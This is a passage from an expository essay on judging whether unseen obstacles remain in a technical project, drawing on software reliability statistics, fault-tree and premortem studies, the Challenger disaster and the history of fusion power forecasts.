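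The results may differ because testers don't search every module equally hard. A module can have a long list of known faults because it is badly written or because someone tested it thoroughly. The reactor model gives every search the same d, so it leaves out the second explanation.

### Extrapolating from failures

Engineers can look at how often a program fails instead of counting its faults. They run it until it fails, fix the fault and run it again. If the fixes work, failures become rarer, and engineers can fit a curve, called a reliability growth model, to the record of failures and extend it to predict later failures. Wood (1996), in *Software Reliability Growth Models*, describes how Tandem Computers used these models to help judge whether software was ready to ship.

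In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA considered a program that failed on 98% of inputs in its first version and 0.077% in its sixth, after engineers had removed one bug at a time. On the fitted curve, each fix cut the failure rate to about a quarter of its previous value. Butler and Finelli then estimated how long it would take to make such a program safe enough to control an aircraft. If it handles ten inputs a second and may have only a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years of testing.

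Even this is optimistic, because the real curve was already flattening. The early fixes had an enormous effect, but each of the last three cut the failure rate by only about a third.

*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) reports similar diminishing returns in tests of a command and control system. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, while the average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. The faults that cause frequent failures show up first, so engineers fix those early and are left with the rare ones. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A fix can also introduce a new fault, and in some large programs that engineers have repaired for years, the next fix is as likely to make things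 worse as better.

A falling rate of discovery can therefore mean either that few obstacles remain or that the remaining ones are hard to find. The difference matters a great deal to anyone who needs a pump never to fail, but hardly at all to a company that wants its pump to run for a month, because a fault that occurs once in 5,000 years probably won't occur in that month.

### Testing without a single failure

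When a test has produced no failures, there is no curve to fit, but its length is still informative. Statisticians use the rule of three: if something has not happened in n trials, its rate is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. A company that has started its pump 300 times without a failure can conclude that the pump fails on less than about 1% of starts.

The number 3 comes from working out how high the failure rate could be before a run without failures would be surprising. If the pump fails on a fraction r of starts, the chance of n starts without a failure is (1 − r)ⁿ, which is about e⁻ʳⁿ. This drops to 5% when rn is about 3. Errickson writes in *The Rule of Three* that the approximation is good when n is above 30.

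John D. Cook points out on his blog that finding no cases of something in a sample gives an unusually precise estimate of its rate. If a mutation appears in none of 10,000 tumours, the uncertainty about its rate is of the order of one in 10,000, compared with one in 100 if it appears in 40% of them. Cook adds that something nobody has seen may still exist, like the coelacanth, a fish that scientists thought had been extinct for millions of years until someone caught one in 1938.

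The rule also shows which faults a test could have revealed. A test of 300 starts has a 0.95 probability of revealing a fault that occurs once in a hundred starts, but only a 0.03 probability of revealing one that occurs once in ten thousand.

This is a serious problem for machines that must be extremely reliable. Regulators require certain airliner systems to have fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure. By the rule of three, a company would need three billion hours of testing without a failure to show that its system met the requirement.

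Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar answer by a different route. They consider someone who has no prior opinion about a program and watches it run for t₀ hours without failing. The chance that it will run for another t hours is then

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the program has an even chance of lasting another 1,000 hours, but only about a one-in-a-thousand chance of lasting a million. To have an even chance of lasting a billion hours, it must already have run for a billion without a failure, which is about 114,000 years. Someone who strongly believed the program was reliable before testing can end up more confident, but almost all of that confidence comes from the prior belief. A tester who can run the program for only 1,000 hours can conclude that it has even odds of lasting a million only if they more or less believed that at the start.

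Butler and Finelli calculate that a program that meets the one-in-a-billion standard for a ten-hour flight would run for an average of about ten billion hours, or 1.14 million years, before failing. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still mean an average wait of 114 years for the first failure, and testers of expensive aircraft systems can rarely afford more than ten copies.

Another idea is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and let the majority decide. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (Butler and Finelli, 1991) gives an example in which each version runs once a second and fails on one run in a million. If the versions fail independently, the chance that two fail together during an hour is about one in a hundred million. But if all three always fail on the same inputs, voting doesn't help, and the chance of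 a failure in an hour is about one in 280. In experiments, separately written versions have been more reliable together than alone, but by much less than independence would imply. Programmers make similar mistakes, and an input that is hard for one team is usually hard for the others.

The software may still be reliable. The Bell system's telephone switches in the United States contained complex software and reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. But people knew how reliable the switches were only because many copies had been in use for years. Littlewood and Strigini conclude that engineers may well build something this reliable without being able to know it beforehand.

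Computers have since become fast enough to simulate far longer tests. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability… – 20 years on* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini stand by the message of their original article. The doubt is now whether the simulation is accurate and whether the testing software can recognise a wrong answer. They also reject the idea, which others had attributed to them, that one numerical limit applies to every system.

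The same arithmetic applies to a record of overcoming obstacles. For someone who starts with no opinion, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that a method will work again after n successes in n tries at (n + 1)/(n + 2). A field that has overcome ten obstacles out of ten therefore has an 11/12 chance of overcoming the next one. But it has only an even chance of overcoming the next eleven in a row, so the record is less reassuring the more obstacles remain.

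### New conditions

All these methods assume that the future will resemble the past. Littlewood and Strigini note that the same operating system can be far more reliable at one site than at another, and that nobody knows how to use tests at one site to calculate its reliability at the other. If the pump company tests its pumps with clean salt and its customers use dirty salt, 300 starts in the laboratory are weak evidence of how the pumps will perform for customers.

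Engineers can sometimes avoid this problem by testing under harsher conditions than a design will face in use. A bridge that holds twice its intended load will almost certainly hold the intended one, because engineers know that load is what matters and that its effects change smoothly. Software usually lacks such a measure of stress. It tends to fail on unusual combinations of events. A program that handles a million requests an hour may still fail on a single request made at midnight on 29 February.

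A project can also enter new conditions by solving a problem. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas compare a bug to a closed door, because users can't reach the code behind it until someone fixes it. They argue that their estimate still covers any bugs behind the door, since only users who reach the door could ever meet them. That is right for a program released as it stands, but not once someone has opened the door. Suppose half of all users crash on the sign-in page. Testers will see this crash many times, so it adds nothing to the count of problems seen only once. After the company fixes it, half of all users go on to pages that nobody has ever tested, and every one of them may crash there. The earlier estimate could have been close to zero. (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas do say that each estimate is valid only for the version that produced it, and that the company should calculate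 a new one as reports come in.)

In technical projects, one obstacle often hides others. If the fuel in an experimental reactor always cracks at 600 degrees, no one can learn what happens to the pipes at 800. Once engineers solve the cracking problem, they can run the reactor hotter and may meet several new obstacles at once. The low rate of discovery just before then was evidence only about obstacles that appear at up to 600 degrees.

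### Possibilities nobody has thought of

Some philosophers doubt that anyone can put a probability on a possibility that nobody has thought of. To revise the probability of a problem after a test finds nothing, one needs to know how likely the test was to reveal the problem if it existed. An engineer can work this out for a cracked casing, but she seems to have no basis for calculating it for "something we haven't thought of".

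Good-Turing partly answers this doubt. The pump company can give an 8% chance to a new cause of breakdown without any idea what the cause will be, because it knows how often new causes have appeared before. Kyle Stanford reasons about scientific theories in much the same way in *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006). He argues that scientists have repeatedly accepted a theory because it was the best they could think of, when their evidence fitted another theory just as well, one that later scientists thought of and adopted. His main examples are nineteenth-century theories of heredity. He infers that today's scientists have probably also failed to think of serious rivals to their fundamental theories. This directly challenges physicists who trust a theory because no one has found an alternative.

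Critics reply that there are far more scientists now, with better instruments and methods, so d has risen and the old record understates how well today's scientists search. The argument is also weaker for engineering, where building the machine can reveal an obstacle that nobody imagined.

Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson discuss how to reason about possibilities one hasn't thought of in *Beyond Uncertainty* (2021). People can't list these possibilities, but they can learn which kinds of situation tend to surprise them and be more cautious there. An engineer who has designed forty water pumps may reasonably expect few surprises from the next one, and more from her first pump for molten salt.

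Steele and Stefánsson also reject what economists call reverse Bayesianism, the rule that someone who thinks of a new possibility should make room for it but keep the old ones in the same proportion to each other. Suppose the engineer thinks a leaking seal is twice as likely as a cracked casing, and then it occurs to her that the salt might corrode metal. She should now think a cracked casing more likely relative to a leaking seal, although she has made no new observation. So a project team can't deal with the unknown just by setting aside a 10% probability for "all other problems" and trusting its other estimates, because an idea that nobody has had yet might change those estimates too.

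If a project has no record of its own, the probability of an unimagined obstacle has to be estimated from a reference class, a set of past projects similar enough to supply base rates. Littlewood and Strigini observe that nobody has a convincing measure of how similar two pieces of software are, and the same is true of most new machines. For the first molten-salt reactor of its kind, one engineer might use the record of all nuclear reactors and another the record of first attempts to build any new machine. They could get very different probabilities without either making an arithmetic mistake.

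## Why people miss obstacles, and why known ones go unreported

People with no comparable projects to judge by often list what might go wrong and set aside some probability for everything else. In 1978 the psychologists Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein tested how well people estimate this catch-all category by asking college students why cars fail to start, as they explain in *Facts vs. Fears* (1980).

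### A list with branches missing

The students looked at a fault tree, a diagram that divides a failure into its possible causes. It had six branches: the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition system, other engine problems and mischief. Each branch listed particular faults. The battery branch, for example, included corroded terminals. The experimenters told the students that these branches probably didn't cover every possibility, so there was also a seventh category, "all other problems". The students then estimated how many of every 100 failures belonged in each category.

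The 93 students who saw the whole tree put 7.8% of failures in the catch-all category. Another 29 saw a tree without the starting, ignition and mischief branches. The first group had blamed those branches for 39% of failures, so the second group should have put 46.8% in the catch-all. They put only 14% there and blamed most of the other failures from the missing branches on the branches they could see. The battery's share rose from 26% to 43%. A third group saw a tree without the other three branches and made the same mistake.

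The experimenters then repeated the test with professional mechanics, who had about 15 years of experience on average.

| Who saw the shortened tree | Branches removed | Catch-all on the full tree | What it should have risen to | What it rose to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | starting, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 46.8% | 14.0% |
| 26 students | battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 61.1% | 22.7% |
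| 16 mechanics | starting, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 44.1% | 21.5% |

On the same shortened tree, the mechanics moved about two fifths of the missing branches' share to the catch-all and the students moved about a sixth, though with so few mechanics the difference may be partly luck. Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive to the missing branches as the students, which seems a little harsh. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, a later study, also found that people who knew more about a subject made a smaller error but still didn't fully correct for what was missing.

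In a second experiment, people who saw a shortened tree also gave a lower overall chance that a car would fail to start. This result matters more for the no-obstacles argument than the size of the catch-all does, because when a project team leaves a kind of problem off its list, the whole project looks safer to anyone who reads the list.

The figures for what the catch-all should have been come from people who saw the full tree, not from garage records, so the experiment shows that the groups disagreed but not which was closer to the truth. The full tree may have misled people too. Craig Fox and Robert Clemen reported in 2005 that people tend to spread probability evenly over whatever categories they see, especially when they know little about the subject. The full tree had seven categories, so an even spread would put a total of 57% in the catch-all and the three branches that the experimenters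 later removed. The shortened tree had four, so an even spread would put only 25% in the catch-all. People may therefore overestimate the listed problems when a list is long and underestimate the unlisted ones when it is short.

#### Why the catch-all stays small

When a branch is removed from the tree, people may not think of the causes it contained. They may also assign those causes to other branches. For example, a loose wire could belong to the ignition or the battery, so someone who sees no ignition branch may count it under the battery. Or people may trust whoever drew the tree to have included everything important, in which case a small catch-all would be reasonable.

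Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *WHERE IS THE FAULT IN FAULT-TREES*, tested these explanations against each other. They varied the credibility of the story behind the tree, and separately examined which causes people could think of and how they sorted causes into categories. The error arose mainly because causes didn't come to mind, and ambiguous categories made it worse. Trust explained none of the error, even though people had clear ideas about what makes a tree credible.

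People who can't think of the causes missing from a list need help thinking of them. Warning them that the list is incomplete might be enough if trust were the explanation. In 1988, Laurette Dubé-Rioux and Russo found the same bias in professional managers, and reduced it by having the managers come up with more causes of their own before making their estimates.

### What experts overlook

Slovic and colleagues also describe a test in which seven internationally known geotechnical engineers predicted how high an embankment could rise before the clay beneath it gave way. Each gave a range meant to have a 50% chance of containing the true height, but none of the seven ranges contained it.

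Engineers who check every part of a machine may overlook how the parts affect one another. The designers of the DC-10 airliner did not realise that a loss of pressure in the cargo compartment would destroy vital controls. At the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, a single fire damaged all five emergency cooling systems because the designers had not kept the systems' electrical cables apart. Designers may also forget the operators. During the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, badly trained operators in a badly designed control room repeatedly misjudged what was wrong with the reactor.

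The Teton Dam in Idaho collapsed in 1976. A congressional committee blamed engineers who were absolutely certain they had solved the many serious problems that came up during construction. They might instead have taken those problems as a reason to expect more. About one new dam in 300 failed when its reservoir first filled, but engineers did not usually calculate a new dam's probability of failure.

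Slovic and colleagues picked these cases because they had gone wrong, so the cases are evidence of what experts can miss but not of how often they miss things.

### Asking people what they don't know

If people forget what isn't in front of them, it might help to ask them what they don't know. Walters, Fernbach and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Known Unknowns*, in three studies with general knowledge questions. They measured overconfidence as the gap between people's average confidence and the share of questions they answered correctly.

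In the first study, 134 students at the University of Colorado Boulder answered ten two-choice questions. For three of the questions, they also listed reasons to be more or less confident, and later rated each reason from 1 (completely known) to 7 (completely unknown). "I don't know how big that country is" would rate near 7. On these three questions, the students were 67.4% confident on average and 62.2% correct. Overconfidence was 3.8 percentage points lower for each extra point in a student's average rating. But students who already felt unsure may have been more likely to mention things they didn't know, so this study can't show that thinking about unknowns lowers confidence.

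The second study was an experiment in which 254 people at the University of California, Los Angeles, answered eight questions with four possible answers each. Before saying how confident they were, one group wrote down two pieces of information they lacked that would help them choose. Another group used an older method, "consider the alternative", writing down two reasons one of their rejected answers might be right. A third group wrote nothing.

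| Group | Average confidence | Correct answers | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No prompt | 61.1% | 37.6% | 23.5 points |
| Consider the unknowns | 56.8% | 41.3% | 15.5 points |
| Consider the alternative | 61.4% | 44.2% | 17.2 points |

Listing unknowns reduced overconfidence by eight points. Only about half of this came from lower confidence. The rest came from a higher share of correct answers, an increase small enough to be due to chance. People who considered the alternative stayed just as confident but got more answers right, perhaps because some noticed they had picked the wrong answer.

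In the third study, 250 people from an online panel answered ten questions without a prompt and then ten with a prompt to list unknowns or consider the alternative. Walters and colleagues drew the questions at random from a large bank, in case those in the earlier studies had been unusually hard. Listing unknowns reduced overconfidence from 5.5 points to 0.8, while considering the alternative reduced it from 4.5 to 3.4. The difference between the two reductions was not statistically significant. The share of correct answers hardly changed with either method.

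Listing unknowns also seemed to help most on subjects where people were normally overconfident. On those subjects, such as the calories in food, the gap fell from 15.3 points to 6.8. It barely changed on subjects where people were normally about right or underconfident. If this is right, the method does more than lower people's confidence on every subject, but the evidence for a difference between the two kinds of subject was borderline.

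These were trivia questions, not forecasts. Someone who doesn't know which of two cars has the larger engine can usually say which facts he lacks, and he could look up the answer. But the designer of a new reactor may lack a fact that nobody knows to look for. Walters and colleagues distinguish unknowns that people would recognise if prompted from those they would first have to learn about. An engineer who has forgotten about corrosion may remember it when a colleague asks what she doesn't know about the salt, but the question won't help if she has never learned that salt corrodes metal.

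### Predicting when something will be finished

In one of the experiments that the psychologists Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross published in 1994, 37 students predicted when they would finish their honours theses. On average they expected to need 34 days and took 55. They had also estimated how long they would need if everything went as badly as it possibly could, and even that average, 49 days, was too short. Only about 30% finished in the time they had predicted.

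The experimenters asked people to think aloud while predicting how long a task would take. People talked mostly about their plans for the task and seldom about how long similar tasks had taken them. They remembered missing earlier deadlines, but blamed this on unusual events, such as a computer breaking down, that had no bearing on the new task. Each explanation may well be true, but someone whose last five projects were late for five different reasons should expect the sixth to be late for another reason.

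Remembering past tasks wasn't enough to correct the error, which disappeared only when the experimenters had people connect those memories to the prediction they were about to make. People who predicted how long someone else would take relied more on that person's record and tended to be too pessimistic.

These experiments are mainly relevant to the last step of the no-obstacles argument, from "people will reach the goal" to "people will reach it soon". They concern small tasks that one person controls, though large engineering projects overrun too.

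### Imagining that the project has failed

Some companies try to find obstacles with a premortem. Before work starts, the leader tells the team to imagine that the project has failed spectacularly, and everyone writes down possible reasons. The psychologist Gary Klein popularized the method in *Performing a Project Premortem* (Klein, 2007), an article in *Harvard Business Review*.

In a 1989 study by Deborah Mitchell, Russo and Nancy Pennington, people who imagined that an event had already happened gave about 30% more reasons for it. Klein cites this one study, and writes that imagining the event makes people 30% better at correctly identifying the reasons. But *The premortem*, a review of the evidence, points out that the researchers found only an increase in the number of reasons. They didn't assess whether the reasons were any good. If the extra reasons were all far-fetched, the team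 would have a longer list but would be no more likely to have found the real obstacle.

Later studies measured more than the number of reasons people gave. In 2010, Veinott and colleagues asked 178 students to assess a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu outbreak. A premortem lowered their confidence in the plan about twice as much as listing its disadvantages, but their confidence recovered most after a premortem once they had thought of solutions. In 2016, Gallop and Bischoff gave 101 experienced programme managers and engineers 45 minutes to find the risks in fitting a torpedo with a new kind of fuse. A panel judged the results without knowing which method each team had used. The premortem teams found more risks that were both creative and plausible than the brainstorming teams, and were better at finding risks that people had missed in the real project on which the exercise was based.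 This is the best evidence that a premortem raises the detection probability, d, though it comes from a single scenario.

A team may also find an obstacle and then carry on as before. *Premortems in Game Development Teams* (Roose, Lehman and Veinott, 2023) followed ten teams through a year-long project. On average, each team thought of almost 18 reasons its game might fail. Many of these reasons were about the game being too complicated, but few teams simplified their plans.

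Premortems can help in a different way, by getting people to mention obstacles they already know about. Klein thinks many projects fail because people are reluctant to voice doubts during planning. In one of his examples, a team was developing software to help military planners organise air campaigns. During the premortem, someone who had been silent until then said the software wouldn't run efficiently on the laptops used in the field. The developers already knew a shortcut that would solve the problem, but they had been reluctant to mention that as well.

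### "I would have heard about it by now"

Most people who judge whether a technology is near have not looked for obstacles themselves. They assume somebody would have told them about any serious one. The philosopher Sanford Goldberg examined this kind of reasoning in *If that were true I would have heard about it by now* (2011).

The reasoning is often sound. A woman who has heard nothing about a war between France and Spain can be confident that there isn't one, although she has never checked. Reporters are watching both countries, they would have noticed a war and published the news at once, and she could hardly have missed it. For an investor who has heard of no obstacle to a new kind of reactor, Goldberg's conditions come to this:

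1. Someone is looking for obstacles.
2. They would have found a serious one by now.
3. They would publish it.
4. The news would have reached the investor.

The investor's detection probability, d, is the product of the chances at each stage. Suppose specialists are certainly looking and have a 0.9 chance of finding an obstacle if there is one. If they find it, they publish it with probability 0.5, and the published news reaches the investor with probability 0.8. Then d is 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.36. An investor who started with a 0.5 probability that an obstacle exists, and has heard of none, should lower it to 0.39. A specialist who started at 0.5 and knows that the search found nothing can lower it to 0.09.

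A better search would hardly help this investor. Even if the specialists were certain to find any obstacle, his d would rise only to 0.4, and the probability would still be 0.38. He would learn much more by finding someone who has seen the test results.

Obstacles can go unnoticed because nobody is looking for them. According to NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002), the agency once calculated its chance of a successful mission and got an unacceptably low answer. The result put NASA off such calculations until after the loss of the Space Shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. In the meantime it used other methods, such as examining how each part of a system might fail. An outsider might have taken the absence of an alarming figure as a good sign, without knowing that NASA had stopped calculating one.

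### The Space Shuttle

*Challenger* broke up 73 seconds after launch, killing its crew of seven. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Rogers Commission, wrote an appendix on the Shuttle's reliability for the commission's report on the accident. He found that working engineers at NASA put the chance of losing a Shuttle on any one flight at roughly 1 in 100, while managers put it as low as 1 in 100,000.

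If the managers' figure were right, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for more than 270 years and expected to lose only one. Feynman compared that figure with the record of earlier rockets, for which a range safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights, or about 1 in 25. Feynman allowed that careful selection of parts and thorough inspection might bring the risk below 1 in 100, but did not think the technology of the time could reach 1 in 1,000. NASA lost two Shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68, before the program ended in 2011. Two losses are too few for a precise estimate, but they fit the engineers' figure far better than the managers'.

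Feynman suggested two explanations for the managers' figure. They may have wanted to reassure the government so that it would keep funding the programme, in which case they knew of a danger and did not report it. Or they may have believed the figure, in which case they had never heard their own engineers' doubts.

Events the night before the launch support the second explanation for at least some officials. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the booster rockets, advised against launching in such cold weather because they feared that the rubber seals in the boosters would fail. NASA officials objected on a call, and the company's managers withdrew the advice. The officials who made the final decision to launch didn't know about the engineers' advice. Any of them who assumed he would have heard by now if the seals were dangerous would have been wrong, even though the people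 looking for the problem had found it and put it in writing.

Earlier flights had also returned with damaged seals, and some people took the safe landings as evidence that the damage was acceptable. Feynman compared this to Russian roulette, in which surviving the first shot is little comfort for the next.

### Secrecy, money and deference

A company that finds a flaw in its reactor has good reasons to keep it quiet, since rivals could use the information and investors might leave. Governments also keep much of their weapons research secret. An outsider's d is zero when he could not have heard about an obstacle even if one existed.

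Secrecy can also hide solutions. A company that has found a way around a well-known obstacle may not want its competitors to know, so outsiders may still believe in the obstacle years after the company has solved it.

Some people's silence is much better evidence than others', because their incentives differ. A short seller makes money when a company's share price falls, so if he has had the reactor's design examined and found a fatal flaw, he has a strong incentive to publish it. A regulator may have a legal duty to do so. If these people have had access to the design and reported nothing, their silence is better evidence for an investor than optimism from any number of the company's own engineers.

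Deference can make one search look like many. Suppose ten engineers approve the molten-salt pump, but nine of them do so only because they trust the tenth, who is a specialist in seals. The investor sees ten approvals, but only one person has looked. It's worse if the specialist checked only the seals and assumed that the others had checked everything else. Each of the ten could then say honestly that nobody had raised any objection to the rest of the pump, when nobody had examined it. (Forecasters of general AI also defer to one another.)

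### Optimists join and doubters leave

The people who know a technology best are usually those who chose to work on it, and people seldom choose to work on something they think is hopeless. Suppose a hundred engineers consider a career in molten-salt reactors, and their estimates of the chance that an obstacle will defeat the technology are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, so the average is 50%. If only those who put the chance below 40% join, the average in the field will be about 20%. A survey of these experts would give this figure even if none of them had done any research yet.

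Obstacles can also go unreported when people leave the field after finding them. An engineer who becomes convinced of a fatal obstacle may move to another field, and a survey five years later won't include her. She may never publish her reasons, because she has nothing to gain from arguing with her former colleagues.

Colin Camerer and Dan Lovallo found a related effect in experiments published in 1999. Subjects decided whether to enter a market in which the more skilled competitors would make money and the others might lose it. Too many entered, and the excess was much larger when the experimenters had recruited people by telling them that skill would matter. These volunteers thought they were good at such things, and apparently did not consider that the others had volunteered for the same reason.

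The experts' estimate of a 20% chance may still be correct, since some of them joined because they understood the technology better than the doubters did. But they also joined partly because they were optimistic, so their optimism isn't new evidence in the way their test results are. An investor deciding how much to discount it could ask people who understand the technology but don't work on it, such as metallurgists from other industries or engineers who have left.

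### Critics and false alarms

Other people are rewarded for naming obstacles, whether or not the obstacles are real. A critic who explains why a reactor will never work may get newspaper interviews and invitations to speak. He will seem right if the reactor is late, and few people will remember what he said if it works after thirty years.

Slovic and colleagues describe how this happened with the hazards of recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. In the 1970s, scientists working on it warned the public that newly created organisms might conceivably escape and cause harm. At first people praised them for being responsible. But in the debate that followed, "the scarier the scenario, the wider the publicity it received," according to an account by J. Rosenberg that Slovic and colleagues quote. Many people forgot that the dangers were hypothetical, and leaders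 of the field soon regretted having mentioned them.

Newspapers choose stories in a similar way. Barbara Combs and Slovic counted the deaths that two American newspapers reported in alternate months over a year. Diabetes killed about 39,000 Americans a year and homicide about 19,000, but the two papers reported one death from diabetes and 486 from homicide. A reader who assumed she would have heard if diabetes killed many people would have been badly mistaken. Similarly, the public is more likely to hear that a reactor might explode than that its seals wear out too quickly, even if the seals are what will stop the project.

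A critic's objection is stronger evidence of a flaw if he rarely objects to sound designs. If critics object to a fraction d of the designs that have a fatal flaw and a fraction a of those that don't (the false-alarm rate), an objection multiplies the odds of a flaw by d/a. Suppose they object to 90% of flawed designs and 60% of sound ones. An objection then raises an even chance of a flaw only to 0.6. If they objected to just 5% of sound designs, it would raise the chance to about 0.95. So a critic's record matters, including the projects he said would fail but that succeeded.

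People inside a field tend to report too few obstacles and critics outside it tend to report too many, but an investor can't correct for this by averaging the two accounts, because both may leave out the same obstacle. For example, critics may warn about explosions that the designers ruled out years ago, while the designers worry privately about the seals.

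## Fusion power: obstacles that appeared only when machines were built

Designers and critics can both miss an obstacle that appears only once someone has built the machine. Physicists working on fusion power have met many such obstacles since the 1950s, and their published forecasts show what they had expected instead.

A fusion reactor would release energy by joining light atomic nuclei, most likely those of deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. Nuclei repel each other, so the fuel must be at around 100 million degrees. At that temperature it is a plasma, a gas whose electrons have separated from their nuclei. To release more energy than it took to heat, the plasma must also be dense enough and hold its heat for long enough, which is measured by its confinement time. The Lawson criterion relates temperature, density and confinement time to the energy gain, Q. This is the fusion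 energy released divided by the energy put into the fuel, so the fuel breaks even at Q = 1. A power station needs a much higher Q, because it loses energy in turning heat into electricity and uses more to run its own equipment. *Progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (Wurzel and Hsu, 2021) describes the Lawson criterion as only one of many equally important factors in whether a design becomes commercial. A reactor must also make its own tritium, survive years of bombardment by neutrons, and produce electricity that people will buy.

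### The forecasts of the 1950s

The Indian physicist Homi Bhabha made a no-obstacles argument when he opened a United Nations conference on atomic energy in Geneva in 1955. He said there was "no basic scientific knowledge in our possession today" to show that controlled fusion was impossible, according to an International Atomic Energy Agency history of the field (IAEA 2008). He called the technological problems formidable. But Enrico Fermi had built the first nuclear reactor less than fifteen years earlier, and Bhabha predicted that people would find a way to control fusion within two decades. TIME reported that some scientists thought this highly optimistic, but he insisted he was being conservative.

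Bhabha was right that no law of physics forbids controlled fusion, but his audience had little chance of hearing about other obstacles because the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union were keeping their fusion experiments secret. Meade (2009) recalls in *50 Years of Fusion Research* that in the early 1950s American physicists expected a quick solution, and that they first had trouble with large instabilities in 1954.

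In a pinch, one of the simplest early machines, an electric current runs through the plasma and creates a magnetic field that squeezes it. This arrangement is unstable because wherever the column of plasma is slightly narrower, the field is stronger and squeezes it further, until the column breaks up. The Swedish physicist Hannes Alfvén observed that when researchers blocked one way out, the plasma escaped by another.

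In January 1958 these instabilities led to a false claim of success. A British machine called ZETA was giving off neutrons, as a plasma hot enough for fusion would. Sir John Cockcroft, who ran Britain's atomic research laboratory at Harwell, told the press he was "90 per cent certain" that fusion had taken place. Within months, physicists found that the neutrons came from a small number of nuclei that instabilities had driven together at high speed, while the rest of the plasma was far too cool. Lev Artsimovich, the head of the Soviet programme, had already seen instabilities produce neutrons in his own laboratory, and he criticised colleagues who took such neutrons as proof that a plasma was hot.

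The three governments lifted their secrecy that year, and at a second Geneva conference in September their scientists discovered they had all been struggling with similar problems. Forecasts became more cautious. Peter Thonemann, a leader of the British work, thought it would take ten years to learn whether fusion could generate electricity and another ten to learn whether it was worth doing. Edward Teller, who had worked on the American hydrogen bomb, believed fusion was possible but would have no practical importance in the twentieth century. He pointed out that radiation would change the properties of a reactor's materials, which would make the energy expensive. He also expected surprises from the experiments and said physicists were not yet clever enough to recognise them.

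Teller's forecast was the best of these. He had more experience of large nuclear projects than most, and he allowed for obstacles that nobody could name yet. Eduard Hintz, a German physicist who attended the conference, later said that journalists would not accept "we don't know", so fusion scientists told them "20 years or more". Hintz thought it might have been a mistake to give any number.

### Fast losses, and a machine that beat expectations

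During the 1960s, physicists learned to suppress the worst instabilities by changing the shape of the magnetic field, but the plasma still leaked. Theory based on collisions between particles implied that doubling the strength of the field would cut the losses to a quarter. In most doughnut-shaped machines, the losses instead seemed to follow a formula that David Bohm had proposed in the 1940s, in which doubling the field only halves them and a hotter plasma leaks faster. A reactor that leaked at this rate would have to be enormous. Theorists had found many small-scale instabilities that might cause the leak, but they could not say which ones did.

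After ten years of such results, physicists had reason to suspect that Bohm's formula was a general law. But in 1968 Soviet physicists reported much better results from T-3, a tokamak, which is a doughnut-shaped machine with a strong current running through the plasma. Many physicists abroad doubted the measurements. A British team took its own laser equipment to Moscow and confirmed in 1969 that the plasma had reached about 12 million degrees. The plasma was keeping its energy about 30 times longer than Bohm's formula predicted. Princeton physicists converted their main machine into a tokamak in six months and soon reproduced the result. So building a machine can also show that an apparent obstacle applies only to earlier designs.

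Confidence returned quickly. An article written about twenty years into fusion research (reprinted in Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2024) described eventual fusion power as "the certainty" and its timing as uncertain.

### The American plan of 1976

After the 1973 oil embargo, governments approved four large tokamaks, in the United States, western Europe, Japan and the Soviet Union. Meade calls these very large steps, taken before the research was finished. The new machines would have at least ten times the plasma current of their predecessors, 35 to 100 times the volume and hundreds of times the heating power.

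The U.S. Energy Research and Development Administration's *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan* (1976) gives five schedules for a demonstration reactor, each with its own level of funding.

| Level of funding | Demonstration reactor | Cost from 1978, in 1978 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| I. Steady research | possibly never | no total |
| II. Moderate growth | early 21st century | $16.2 billion |
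| III. Aggressive | 1998 | $15.5 billion |
| IV. Accelerated | early to mid-1990s | $14.8 billion |
| V. Maximum effort | around 1990 | $20.1 billion |

The third schedule was the reference case. The second was slower but would cost more in total because the laboratories would have to run for longer. The planners knew there were obstacles and listed 21 areas that needed work, four in physics and the rest in engineering, including superconducting magnets, tritium, materials, maintenance and cost. They also warned that a decision in 1979 to wait for more information could delay the reactor from 1998 to 2004.

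One of the four physics questions was how well larger and hotter machines would confine their plasma. In about 1979, results from an MIT tokamak that heated its plasma only with the plasma's own current suggested that confinement would improve strongly with density and size. But in 1981, physicists used powerful external heating and found that the more they heated the plasma, the worse it held its energy. Meade writes that this threatened the aims of the large tokamaks then under construction and of any reactor based on them.

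The next year, physicists at the ASDEX tokamak in Germany discovered that the plasma suddenly became calmer and kept its heat much better above a certain heating power. This state, called H-mode, later became the standard way of running large machines, long before physicists understood it. *Physicists Finally Solve a 40-Year-Old Mystery About Fusion Plasma* (Lee, 2026) reports that nobody could reliably predict how much heating would trigger H-mode until a team in Lausanne published a model in 2026.

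Nobody could have discovered the loss of confinement, or how to avoid it, on a machine with weak heating. By 1997 JET, the European machine, had produced 16 megawatts of fusion power at a Q (the ratio of fusion power to heating power) of about 0.65.

#### Was it only a lack of money?

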